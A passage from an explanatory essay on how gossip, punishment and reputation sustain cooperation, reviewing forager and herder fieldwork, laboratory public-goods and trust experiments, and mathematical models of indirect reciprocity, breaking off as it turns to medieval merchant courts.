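
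The evidence from the Ju/'hoansi supports Boehm more clearly than Wrangham. Groups made all 29 complaints about big shots, and the talk behind offenders' backs was about organising punishment. But no coalition killed anyone, and the harshest outcome was ostracism, in two cases. The absence of killings isn't strong evidence against Wrangham, because a few executions per generation could matter to evolution and 14 weeks of note-taking would probably miss them.

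Ingram, Piazza and Bering (2007) argue in *The adaptive problem of absent third-party punishment* that language created a selective pressure found in no other species, because people could now be punished for breaking a norm by others who weren't there. They think humans evolved the ability to represent what others believe about their actions and intentions partly in response to this pressure. In a group without language, people would only need to behave well in front of anyone able to punish them.

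Their evidence is an observational study of tattling in two preschools and an experiment in which people shared out money under threat of gossip. The participants in both already had language, so the studies can show that reputation matters to us but not why the ability evolved. The Ju/'hoansi conversations can't settle the matter either, because the theory depends on whether critics had witnessed the offence. Wiessner didn't record this, though she did record whether the targets were present for the criticism.

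A group without language could still enforce some cooperation. *Confrontational scavenging as a possible source for language and cooperation*, by Derek Bickerton and Eörs Szathmáry, considers early humans who had to drive other scavengers off a carcass. Anyone who stayed away would get less food, and this punishment requires only memory and the ability to recognise individuals. It works because everyone at the carcass can see who is missing, so it wouldn't catch someone who hid meat on the way home. Traces might expose such a cheat, but other primates seem poor at reading them. Gärdenfors (2021), in *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure*, describes vervet monkeys that call when they see a predator but ignore an antelope carcass in a tree, a sign that a leopard is near.

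Bickerton and Szathmáry also saw a circularity in the subject, and von Heiseler's *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* (2022) starts from it. Punishment requires shared norms, which are hard to establish without language. But language requires listeners who believe what they hear, and lying is easy. B's warning about A would have been useless to the first listeners unless they already had some reason to trust B.

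### Does anybody pay to punish?

*Strong reciprocity* is the view that people reward fair behaviour and punish unfair behaviour even when doing so leaves them worse off overall and they can expect nothing in return. A group of strong reciprocators could enforce its norms without talking, provided that one of them saw each offence. The best evidence for strong reciprocity comes from laboratory games in which people pay to fine strangers they will never meet again.

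Wiessner looked for strong reciprocity among the Ju/'hoansi by ruling out selfish explanations for criticism. A quarter of her 171 cases were ordinary disputes between two people, which direct reciprocity can explain. Fear of punishment for staying silent couldn't explain the rest, because she had never seen anyone punished for that in all her years with them. Family loyalty explained a little, since the first critic's parents, children and siblings made up 19% of those who joined in but only 10% of the village. People didn't seem to be showing off to potential mates or rivals either. Young unmarried adults criticised least, and frequent critics acquired a name that means "biting thing". She concluded that the data lend "some support" to strong reciprocity, but acknowledged that critics also benefit from living in a stable and harmonious group.

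Guala, in *Reciprocity* (2012), argues that even this cautious conclusion is too generous. He separates the absolute cost of punishing, or what the punisher loses, from the relative cost, or how much worse off the punisher ends up than those who stayed out of it. When a village drives somebody away, critics and bystanders both lose a neighbour, so the relative cost is small. He also doesn't count broken relationships as the kind of material cost the theory requires. Since the few fights in Wiessner's sample caused no serious injuries, he puts the material cost to punishers at close to zero.

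He finds the same pattern elsewhere. Hadza foragers in Tanzania mostly deal with a slacker by moving camp. Among the Mbuti of central Congo, a hunter named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal to flee. The others found out, criticised him behind his back on the walk home, and confronted him in camp. When one of them suggested that he leave, he apologised, because the few families in his group couldn't hunt alone. The others then took all his meat and ate it, so they gained food by punishing him, though somebody later brought him dinner.

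One reply is that Guala defines cost too narrowly. Ju/'hoansi get food through their relationships, so a critic whose neighbours stop sharing loses something material. A second reply is that criticism can be risky even if its average cost is low. Of the eight targets who openly defended themselves, four got into a fight, and people may have kept the average down by staying silent whenever a fight seemed likely.

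I think Guala is mostly right here. People who avoid punishing when they expect to lose by it are poor evidence for a theory that people punish even at a loss to themselves. Later events also support his view. Wiessner reports that from 1993 to 2003, as alcohol spread, homicide among the Ju/'hoansi rose enormously and offenders faced few consequences. Punishing had become so dangerous that even the people most inclined to do it gave up, and the government began supporting councils of traditional leaders to deal with the disruption.

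### Deserters among the Turkana

The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, punish each other more severely and on a much larger scale. They have no central government, but a few hundred of their men will gather to raid cattle from a neighbouring people. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied 88 recent raids. Most of the warriors are neither kin nor everyday companions, and each has about a 1% chance of dying in a raid. Each would be safer letting the others fight, and men deserted in 43% of the raids (Yirka, 2011, *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation*).

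After the warriors return, people criticise a coward or deserter. In serious cases his age-mates, a close group of men born within four to seven years of one another, may fine him or tie him to a tree and beat him. Some of these men may have been on the raid, but anyone who stayed at home has to rely on what the returning warriors say, so the punishment depends on reports in a way that mocking a show-off in camp does not.

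Mathew and Boyd conclude that punishment sustains this cooperation at least in part. Their evidence is less direct than that of Wiessner, who heard the criticism herself. They relied on interviews with 118 men. According to their *Supporting Information*, they recruited these men in a trading town because raids made the outlying settlements too dangerous. The beatings also don't show that punishers act against their own interests. A deserter endangers the men beside him, so they have a selfish reason to deter him, and when they beat him as a group, each man takes little risk.

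The age-mates risk disapproval if they leave the beating to others. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees another man's cowardice. They disapproved of the warrior if he did nothing, and even more if he punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They were more tolerant of a punished man who hit back if he had not deserved the punishment. They also thought it wrong to punish without consulting others. This rule gives some protection against false reports, since an accuser must persuade several other men before anyone gets hurt.

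These judgements were about fictional warriors. Mathew found no reported case of the Turkana directly sanctioning a real man for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to spot, or that milder consequences are enough to deter them.

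## Laboratory groups given gossip, punishment or both

When the Ju/'hoansi criticise somebody, the same words often both spread the news and punish the offender, so researchers can't tell from field notes how much each contributes. Experimenters can separate the two by letting some groups pass on reports and others impose fines.

### Fines for what everyone has just seen

In the best-known experiment on fines, group members could see all misbehaviour. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students at the University of Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and each token put in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing one reduced the student's own earnings by 0.6 but raised the group's total by 0.6. Every student played ten rounds with fines and ten without. Some stayed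 in one group, while others joined a new random group each round.

In the rounds with fines, students saw what each of the other three had contributed and could then pay to reduce their earnings. Each penalty point took away 10% of what the target had earned in that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token and later points cost more, so taking away all of someone's earnings cost 30. The computer shuffled the order in which it listed contributions, so even in a fixed group nobody could tell which member had cheated in an earlier round, and students could punish only for contributions in the current round.

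Selfish players would never pay for a fine in the last round, and by the usual backward reasoning they wouldn't pay in earlier rounds either. The threat should therefore have been empty. The longer working paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999), gives these average contributions out of 20:

| Groups | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, with fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, with fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
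| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, a student who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average, and so lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings.

In the sessions without fines, students saw only the group's total, so seeing individual contributions, rather than the threat of fines, may have made students contribute in the sessions with fines. Fehr and Gächter tested this in two extra sessions, where students could see every contribution but couldn't fine anyone. These students contributed no more than those who saw only the total.

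### Notes to the next group

A cheat who moves to a new group escapes the people who saw the cheating. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) tested whether reports to the new group work as well as fines from the old one. They recruited 265 Americans online to play the game from the earlier example, in which four players have 10 points each and the pot doubles. The game lasted four rounds, and nobody met the same partner twice. After each round, players saw what every member of their group had contributed.

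In the gossip condition, players could then write up to three free notes about the other members. The software showed each note to the target's next group before that group decided what to contribute. One player wrote that another had contributed only half and was "Probably kind of a jerk".

In the punishment condition, players could assign up to five deduction points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 and the target 3, as in a later experiment by Fehr and Gächter, *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002). Targets learned how many points they had received but not from whom. A third condition offered both notes and deduction points, and a control condition offered neither.

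Players who could gossip contributed an average of 7.4 points a round, compared with 6.4 for those who couldn't. If gossip had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Players who could fine others contributed 7.2, compared with 6.6 for those who couldn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty around each gap is about half a point, so the experiment doesn't establish that gossip raised contributions more than fines did.

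Fines had less room to raise contributions here than in Zurich, because players without them still contributed about two-thirds of their points, compared with less than a fifth among the Zurich strangers. Four rounds may also have been too few for fines to have much effect. They made no difference in the first two rounds but seemed to raise contributions in the last two, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fines become more worthwhile in longer games.

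Earnings differed much more than contributions did. A player would earn 40 points over the four rounds if nobody ever contributed, and 80 if everybody always contributed everything. The averages and differences that Wu and colleagues report imply these totals:

| Options | Average earnings over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3 |
| Gossip | 66.7 |
| Fines | 48.5 |
| Gossip and fines | 61.8 |

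Each point contributed to the pot is doubled, so it raises the group's total earnings by 1 point. Each deduction point lowers the total by 4, because the punisher loses 1 and the target loses 3. The group breaks even on a deduction point only if it leads to four extra points of contributions later.

Players who had only fines earned 14.8 points less than the control players, or 3.7 less per round. If they contributed at least as much as the control players, each must have handed out nearly one deduction point per round, or more. The extra contributions came to only about 0.6 points per player per round, far too little to make up for the points lost to fining. Sending a note doesn't reduce anyone's earnings, so any extra contribution it prompts raises the group's total.

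Gossip raised earnings by an average of 8.4 points. The gain was 13.3 points in groups that could also impose fines, but only 3.4 in groups that could not, which is about the size of the statistical uncertainty and could be chance. The clearest result is therefore that gossip limited the damage done by fines. Wu and colleagues found that people fined less when they could also write notes, perhaps because a note let them express the same disapproval without paying.

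The design favoured gossip by making notes free, but it also limited what gossip could do, because players who read a bad note couldn't avoid its target or withhold their contribution from that person alone. Some participants also dropped out or never logged in, and the experimenters filled their places by playing a standard strategy, which adds noise to the results.

### A threat or a reminder

After the public goods game, the same people played a trust game in which nobody could gossip or impose fines. An investor with 10 points could send any number of them to a responder. The experimenters tripled what the investor sent, and the responder decided how much to return. Investors who had been able to gossip sent 7.9 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the others. Responders who had been able to gossip returned 40% of what they received, compared with 32% for the others. An investor breaks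 even when a responder returns a third, so on average investors gained by sending points only when responders had been able to gossip. Whether people had been able to impose fines made no clear difference.

Fear of being reported can't directly explain this result, since nobody could report anything any more. Wu and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation had turned people towards long-term mutual benefit. But the notes also told readers that contributing was right, so any talk about norms might have had the same effect. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the mere opportunity to communicate might explain their findings.

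*Norm Talk and Human Cooperation* (Shank, Kashima and colleagues, 2019) compared gossip with *injunctions*, messages that are about what people should do and don't accuse anyone. The first experiment put 212 people into 53 groups of four for 31 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player contributed all or none of a 100-point allowance, then learned only how many of the others had contributed.

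Groups in the control condition never communicated. In the other groups, after every five rounds, the software told each player how often one member had contributed and let the player send a message to a different member. Players chose what to say from menus. They could report on the first member and express approval or disapproval, send an injunction such as "We should contribute a lot to the group", or do both. The receiver could agree or disagree.

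Contributions fell steadily in the silent groups. In the groups that could talk, they jumped after every exchange of messages and then declined until the next one. This looks more like the effect of a reminder wearing off than fear of exposure. All five rounds between exchanges counted equally towards the next report, so a player worried about that report had no reason to contribute more in the first round than in later ones.

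The first experiment can't separate the effects of the two kinds of message, because players could combine them. Across the later experiments, Shank and colleagues found that gossip and injunctions both sustained cooperation by making people think of the norm. They also found signs that the two work differently. When a receiver agrees with an injunction, both parties confirm that the norm holds. Gossip draws attention to the status that contributors gain and the damage that free riders suffer.

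Some of the benefit that Wu and colleagues measured may therefore not come from tracking cheats. An injunction doesn't help C recognise A, but it can still make both of them contribute more for a few rounds. That would be an easy way to help a group whose members are mostly willing to cooperate, though it offers little protection against someone who knows the norm and plans to ignore it.

Talking doesn't always increase cooperation, either. Shank and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 by Kinukawa, Saijo and Une, in which members of six-person groups talked face to face with one, two or all of the others. Cooperation increased with the number of people each member could talk to, but those who spoke to only one other person cooperated no more than people who spoke to nobody.

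### Gossip about a visible record

In Wu's experiment, players who couldn't gossip knew nothing about their new partners' past. The gossip condition therefore added both information and other people's opinions. A shared log of contributions would have supplied only the information.

Sommerfeld and colleagues came closer to that comparison in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007). Their players decided whether to help partners after seeing what those partners had done before, reading other players' comments about it, or both. The comments influenced players even when they could also see what their partners had done, and the researchers concluded that gossip has considerable power to manipulate.

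This is odd if reports matter only for their facts, because these readers already had them. It also contrasts sharply with the behaviour of the Purdue students, who largely ignored the record of how their partners had treated others. One possible explanation is that a comment also conveys how someone else judged the behaviour, which a bare record leaves out. If so, commenters might still be able to manipulate a group that has a perfect log.

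The effect on overall cooperation was less consistent. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) reports that the 2007 study found less cooperation when players relied on gossip than on direct observation, but a second study by Sommerfeld and colleagues found more. The difference seems to depend on how much the gossipers knew. Single comments based on incomplete information lowered cooperation, while comments based on complete information raised it. Most gossip outside the laboratory is also based on incomplete information.

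### Reports that serve the reporter

Testori and colleagues also criticise earlier experiments for giving people little reason to lie. In one that they cite, 75% of the gossip was truthful, 7% was untruthful and the rest was unclear. To see what might happen with worse motives, they built a computer simulation, so their results describe programmed agents and not people. Agents meet in pairs, cooperate or defect, and then tell their current partner about their previous one. What they report depends on their type:

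| Type of gossiper | If the previous partner cooperated | If the previous partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-social | Reports cooperation | Reports defection |
| Self-serving | Reports defection | Reports defection |
| Venting | Reports nothing | Reports defection |

At the start, each agent cooperates about half the time. All agents believe whatever they hear, and they become more willing to cooperate with another agent after good news about it and less willing after bad news.

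With random pairing, cooperation ended up at roughly 15 to 25%. Agents who heard pro-social gossip cooperated about as much as those who relied on their own experience alone, while self-serving and venting gossip both reduced cooperation further. In this model, only honest gossip raised cooperation, and only when most agents were cooperative to begin with. When most agents tended to defect, honest gossip spread mainly bad news and made everyone less cooperative.

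The venting agents' reports are always true, but they mention only defections, so an agent that cooperates nine times out of ten gets a reputation based only on the one time it defects. A careful listener could treat silence as evidence of cooperation, but these agents don't. Real talk can be just as skewed towards bad behaviour, as it was among the Ju/'hoansi.

When agents could choose their partners, cooperation rose to 85–90%, and the gossipers' motives made little difference. Agents that had cooperated with each other kept choosing each other, which protected them from most of the harm that bad information could cause.

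The simulation leaves out deterrence, a major reason to expect gossip to work. Its agents react to what they hear about others but never behave better because someone might report them. It therefore tests only whether reports help agents decide whom to cooperate with. A self-serving gossiper would probably also weaken deterrence, since an agent that gets a bad report whatever it does has no reason to cooperate for the sake of its reputation.

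In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, Giardini, Vilone and colleagues (2021) gave participants a motive to lie. The 160 students in Valencia, who used the names of moons as pseudonyms, played two blocks of ten rounds in groups of four. After each block, they had five minutes to send one another preset messages about who cooperated. At the end, two randomly chosen leaders picked teams for a more profitable final round. In half of the sessions, only the team that contributed more kept its earnings from that round. Players could hope to be picked early by appearing generous or by making rivals appear stingy.

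Of the messages that began "I know that", 62% were truthful and 22% were false. In the remaining 16%, the sender claimed to know about somebody they had never played with. Excluding those, about three in four messages were accurate, whereas random ones would be right half the time. Competition between the teams didn't make people less honest, since 64% of all "I know that" messages were truthful in the competitive sessions and 61% in the others. In the competitive sessions, students who contributed more tended to send more truthful messages, but across both kinds of session contributions explained only about 5% of the variation in truthfulness.

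Students could also begin a message with "Someone told me that", and 39% of these messages were false. Giardini and colleagues interpret the wording as a way to avoid blame, since others can't easily hold a sender responsible for only passing on a rumour.

Reports that are right three times in four are accurate enough to be useful if listeners compare them, since the majority of three independent reports will be right about 83% of the time. But people may not take advantage of this. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) asked 309 Dutch adults about gossip they had recently sent or heard, four times a day for ten days. Recipients rated 63% of what they heard as definitely true, and hearing something from more sources had no detectable effect on how much they believed it. Some caution about extra sources is sensible, because three people repeating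 secondhand gossip may all have heard it from the same liar.

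## Agents that each keep their own record: disagreement about who is good

When C receives a true report, it learns what A did but still has to decide whether to think worse of A. If A refused to help someone, A may have been committing an offence or punishing that person for an earlier one.

Theorists model this decision with an *assessment rule*, which determines how an observer judges an agent that has just given or refused help. An *action rule* determines whom an agent helps. In the simplest models, each agent considers every other agent either good or bad and helps those it considers good.

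### Counting every refusal as an offence

Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest assessment rule, *image scoring*, in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that under this rule, an agent's reputation depends on whether it helped others in the past, regardless of who they were. In the simplest version, an agent is good if its last act was to help and bad if it was to refuse.

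Suppose everybody sees everything and C meets A, who has a bad score. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing saves C 1 today but gives C a bad score, so tomorrow's partner will withhold a gift worth 3. C therefore does better by giving to A whenever γ is above 1/3. But a player needs a γ of at least 1/3 to have any reason to give even to a good partner. Players patient enough to cooperate therefore have no reason to punish, and if nobody punishes, A loses nothing by having a bad score.

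Even among players who do punish, one mistake starts an endless chain of refusals. If C accidentally refuses a good partner, D refuses C the next day and gets a bad score for it, then E refuses D, and so on. Each new mistake starts another chain.

### Excusing a refusal

The remedy is to make the verdict on a donor depend on who was helped or refused. *The Reciprocity Gradient* calls this second-order assessment, and it calls a refusal excused in this way *justified punishment*. The table gives the verdict on the donor under image scoring and three second-order rules, as set out in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024).

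| Donor's action | Recipient's standing | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Gives | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under *stern judging*, C stays good if it refuses A but becomes bad if it helps. *Simple standing* is more lenient, and C stays good either way. Both rules also stop the chain of refusals, because D stays good after refusing C, and C becomes good again as soon as it helps D.

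Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable. They let the verdict also depend on the donor's earlier standing, which gives eight possible situations and 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. Pairing each of these with each of 16 action rules gives 4,096 strategies. Eight of them, known as the *leading eight*, keep cooperation stable. All eight rate helping a good recipient as good and refusing to help one as bad, but they differ in how they rate conduct towards bad recipients. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two that don't use the donor's earlier standing.

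D can excuse C only if D has heard about A too. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that D has. In their model, one observer sees each interaction and passes the verdict to everyone, so everyone shares the observer's mistakes. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, identify every stable rule in this public case, including the leading eight, and allow for several kinds of error.

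### One misperceived gift

Now suppose each agent keeps its own record. Four honest players, B, C, D and E, all use stern judging and begin the week thinking well of one another. On Monday E gives to C, but B misperceives this and records a refusal.

| Day | What happens | B's verdict on the donor | C's verdict | D's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | E gives to C | E is bad (a mistake) | E is good | E is good |
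| Tuesday | B refuses E | B is good | B is bad | B is bad |
| Wednesday | C refuses B | C is bad | C is good | C is good |
| Thursday | D gives to C | D is bad | D is good | D is good |

On Tuesday B refuses to help a player it considers a cheat, but C and D consider that player honest. On Thursday D helps C, whom B considers bad. Under stern judging, helping a bad player is bad, so B now considers D bad too. By Thursday night B thinks badly of the other three and they think badly of B, although all four have applied the same rule correctly since Monday.

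The split is permanent unless somebody makes another mistake. B judges C, D and E bad whenever they help one another, because it considers them all bad, and they judge B bad whenever it refuses to help one of them, because they consider one another good. More generally, stern judging can divide a group into two camps that each consider their own members good and the other camp's members bad, and every act then confirms these judgments.

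Simple standing lets this group recover. Under that rule B still thinks well of D on Thursday, because helping is never bad. B will help D when they meet, and that restores B's standing with everyone. C and E regain their good standing with B the next time they help anyone.

### The leading eight without a shared record

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested all eight rules under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*. In their main simulations, 50 players meet in random pairs. The two players involved always learn what the donor did, and each of the others learns it with probability 0.9. Anyone who learns of an act has a 5% chance of mistaking a gift for a refusal or the reverse. About 45 players learn of each act, so on average more than two of them get it wrong.

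Players could follow the rule under test, always give, or always refuse. They tended to copy others who earned more, and very occasionally tried a strategy at random. A gift took 1 from the giver's payoff and added 5 to the recipient's. The table shows how much of the time each strategy prevailed, and always giving accounts for the small remainder.

| Rule under test | Time the group followed it | Time everybody always refused |
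|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| L2, consistent standing | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6, stern judging | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7, staying | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| L8, judging | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The rules fail for different reasons. Under L3 to L6, a bad player can earn a good reputation by refusing another bad player, so unconditional refusers can earn one by refusing each other. In a mixed population with equal numbers of rule-followers, givers and refusers, the rule-followers considered 31% to 50% of the refusers good. This is why simple standing does so badly here, even though it resolved the quarrel between B and the others. Under stern judging, verdicts also became random eventually. L8 players ended up considering everybody bad, so the 50% in the table includes no cooperation.

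With L1 and L7, the group cycled between strategies. Unconditional givers did slightly better than the rule-followers and replaced them. Refusers then exploited the givers, and after a long time the rule-followers returned.

Only consistent standing competed successfully against both. Like stern judging, this rule has exactly one right action in every situation, but when two bad players meet, that action is to help. Even so, the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. Even when everyone could see every act, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%. Hilbe and colleagues also found that variants differing from consistent standing in a single verdict or action could sometimes invade.

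The players in these simulations never talk to one another, so the results show how fragile the leading eight are when nobody compares notes.

### Why opinions have to overlap

Murase and Hilbe later proved that no cooperative rule, including these eight, is evolutionarily stable if opinions are statistically independent, meaning that one member's view of B gives no clue to another's.

Suppose C meets B while D watches. How C's choice affects its reputation with D depends on what D thinks of B. C would like to help B if D thinks B is good and refuse if D thinks B is bad, but C knows only its own opinion of B, which doesn't help it guess D's. So C gains nothing by treating partners it thinks are good differently from those it thinks are bad. C should help everyone if helping improves its reputation enough to make up for what it gives away, and otherwise it should help no one.

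Their equations show that under stern judging with independent opinions, each member eventually thinks well of exactly half the others. If C gives to B, D approves when it thinks B good and disapproves when it thinks B bad, and these are equally likely. If C refuses, D is also equally likely to approve or disapprove. Giving therefore does nothing for C's reputation, and C does best by always refusing.

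Simple standing has the opposite problem. If observers get 2% of their verdicts wrong, members think well of 87.5% of the others, and a player who always gives is 84 percentage points more likely to receive help than one who never does. With b = 3, each gift returns 2.52 on average for a cost of 1. C therefore does best by helping everyone, including known cheats, but a group of players who do this has no defence against A.

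At the exact balance between these two cases, a donor gets back what it gives up, but every strategy then earns the same, so nothing stops other strategies from entering the population. Murase and Hilbe's proof covers populations with at most two strategies, and they leave open whether a mixture of more could last.

Cooperation therefore requires correlation between agents' opinions. Murase and Hilbe measure this as the chance that D thinks well of B, given that C does. The chance is 1 with a shared record, and with independent opinions it is no higher than D's chance of thinking well of any given agent. Shared experiences and gossip both raise it.

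### How much gossip is enough

In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much gossip a group needs. In their model, all members play with one another, and then each member judges every donor by one randomly chosen act. The members then gossip for a period, and the cycle repeats until reputations settle.

Gossip can spread between peers or from a single source. In each round of peer-to-peer gossip, every member asks a random peer about a given person and adopts that peer's opinion. In a group of N, T rounds multiply disagreement by e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. In single-source gossip, one member is chosen at random and each of the others consults that member with probability Q, which multiplies disagreement by 1 − Q². Any amount of one kind therefore has an exact equivalent in the other.

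This gossip helps only because more members come to hold the same opinion, so C can use its own view of B to predict D's. It doesn't make opinions more accurate, because copying leaves the average opinion of each member unchanged and may well replace a correct opinion with a mistaken one.

Write r for b/c, u for the chance of a wrong verdict and e for the chance that a donor who means to give fails to. Under stern judging, cooperation can last only if r exceeds r* = 1/((1 − 2u)(1 − e)) and τ exceeds

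τ* = log[(2 − r/(r − 1/(2(1 − u)))) × r/(r − r*)]

With both kinds of error at 2%, the formula gives these minimums for a group of 100:

| b/c | Rounds of asking a random peer | Chance of consulting the common source |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 51 | 63% |
| 3 | 21 | 43% |
| 5 | 12 | 33% |
| 10 | 6 | 24% |

The minimum amount of gossip is enough to stop defectors from taking over, but many members still distrust each other. At b/c = 3 and 21 rounds of gossip, members think well of only about 60% of the others. About 100 rounds raise this to 90%, and unlimited gossip raises it to 96%.

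Asking peers also takes far more questions than consulting a common source. If 100 members each ask one question about each of 100 people, 21 rounds come to 210,000 questions, while consulting a common source 43% of the time takes about 4,300. The number of peer-to-peer rounds needed grows in proportion to the group, so a group of 1,000 needs 209, but its members still need to consult the common source only 43% of the time. However, everyone who consults the source also copies its mistakes.

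*Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016) appears to find the opposite effect of size. Its cooperators needed at least five stages of gossip to outcompete defectors in groups of four, but only two in groups of 20. Those agents used image scoring, chose their partners, and learned through gossip about others they had not observed. Larger groups may have given them more to learn at each stage. Group size probably affects gossip that fills gaps in knowledge differently from gossip that settles disagreements.

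Errors in retelling increase the amount of gossip needed in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, and if errors are frequent enough, even endless gossip achieves less than a shared record would. Biased errors can be less harmful than random ones. If members sometimes pass on a bad reputation as a good one, but seldom the reverse, the group needs less gossip. When errors are frequent, even a strong bias towards slander can help, because members who all hear the same slander agree with one another. This is a good reason not to treat agreement as evidence that a group's reports are true.

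*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses the same measure of gossip to study assessment rules extracted from language models. It allows a verdict to be any number between 0 and 1, so researchers can put a model's average judgement into the equations.

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, ask whether agents trained by trial and error would respond to gossip in the same way. Each agent forms opinions from what it sees and averages them with those of other agents within a set radius, which can be zero, local or unlimited. The size of the radius affected cooperation in both games tested. In one, agents gather apples, which stop growing back in an area that has been stripped bare. Spreading reputations in this game led to higher rewards and more peaceful, sustainable behaviour. But the software adds an agent's reputation directly to its reward, so agents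 are rewarded for a good reputation whether or not others treat them better for it. The experiment therefore shows much more about how the reach of gossip affects agents that already care about their reputation than about why agents would care.

Some researchers have looked for rules that need less agreement. According to Lab Manager, a trade magazine, a team that includes Kawakatsu and Plotkin found that observers can sustain cooperation if they look at several of a person's actions and forgive some bad ones, a method the team calls "look twice, forgive once". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* describes another approach, which grades reputations more finely than good or bad. Either change should stop one misperceived gift from ruining E's reputation. However, Murase and Hilbe's argument also applies to finer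 grades. As long as opinions remain independent, observers can't tell someone who follows the rule from someone who gives equally often at random.

### Why anyone would report truthfully

Kawakatsu's gossipers garble their reports at fixed rates, but in *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022), agents choose what to report. In the paper's first model, agents in a very large population meet in random pairs and decide whether to help each other. Each then gives the other a tag of 0 or 1, which the other's next partner will see. A group that follows stern judging can start out cooperative and honest, but an agent again gains nothing by telling the truth and would do just as well by tagging at random.

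Agents that report honestly in code must also agree on what the code means. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation among their language-model agents dropped sharply when the agents could send only a 0 or a 1 and had no agreed meaning for either.

In the second model, Odouard and Price find a state in which helping and truthful reporting support each other. It requires three conditions:

- The rule must be *aligned*, meaning that it rewards the conduct it prescribes. Image scoring fails this test because it tells agents to refuse defectors and then marks them down for doing so.
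- Agents must also act as third-party observers and judge whether others report truthfully. Lying costs an agent its good standing, and so does staying silent.
- Agents must occasionally make mistakes. If everybody always cooperated, an agent that helps absolutely everyone would look exactly like one that refuses cheats, and such agents could gradually multiply until a defector arrived to exploit them. Mistakes produce a steady trickle of badly tagged agents, which exposes those who would help anybody.

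The second condition gives B a selfish reason to report A, which the models in earlier sections lacked. But this condition requires another witness, and there was none on Monday. The tags also spare these agents the trouble that B had with E, because everyone who meets an agent can read its tag. With private records, C and D would mistake B's sincere report that E refused to help for a lie and punish B.

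*Explaining the evolution of gossip* suggests another reason to speak. In its simulations, gossip spreads because people cooperate with gossipers, who therefore prosper. This rewards B for being known as a gossiper, whether or not any particular story is true. However, *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* notes that punishing someone through gossip takes little effort but becomes risky if the target finds out who talked.

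Laboratory evidence on keeping gossip honest is discouraging. In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) recruited 234 students in Budapest to play with changing partners, with payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 3. From the sixth round, players could send each other happy, neutral or sad faces about other players, and they privately rated everyone's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Players' earnings also depended on whether their average rating was above or below that of five rivals, which gave everyone a reason to disparage those rivals.

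The experimenters tried two safeguards. In some sessions, players could cross-check by asking for a second opinion about the same person. In others, they could answer a message with one of their own, in the hope that the exchange would create a bond. Cooperation averaged 30.9% with cross-checking, 40.3% with bonding and 41.8% with neither.

Players sent more negative gossip about rivals than about others. Cross-checking curbed this when little money depended on ratings, but not when a lot did. Players who could cross-check also gave each other the lowest ratings, an average of 37.5 compared with 47.9 with no safeguard, so second opinions may have made them more suspicious but no better informed. Each combination of safeguard and stakes ran in only two sessions, so some of these differences could be due to the particular groups.

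Higher stakes raised cooperation from 31.7% to 43.7%, even though they gave players more reason to lie. Helping a partner cost 500 forints. In the high-stakes sessions, each rating point above the rivals' average earned 20 forints, so a 25-point lead covered that cost in a single round. In the low-stakes sessions, each point earned 2 forints, so even a 100-point lead would have earned only 200.

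## Merchants and online sellers: shared records of who cheated

When agents each keep their own record, one misperceived gift can set honest agents against one another. A shared record prevents this, but somebody has to run it, and it helps only if traders check it before they deal and victims report who cheated them. Both eBay and medieval merchants who traded with strangers from distant towns had to solve these problems.

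### A judge who can't make anyone pay

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models merchants at gatherings such as the Champagne fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries. A merchant might show a sample and promise to deliver the rest later. If he broke the promise after the fair ended, no judge could seize his goods.

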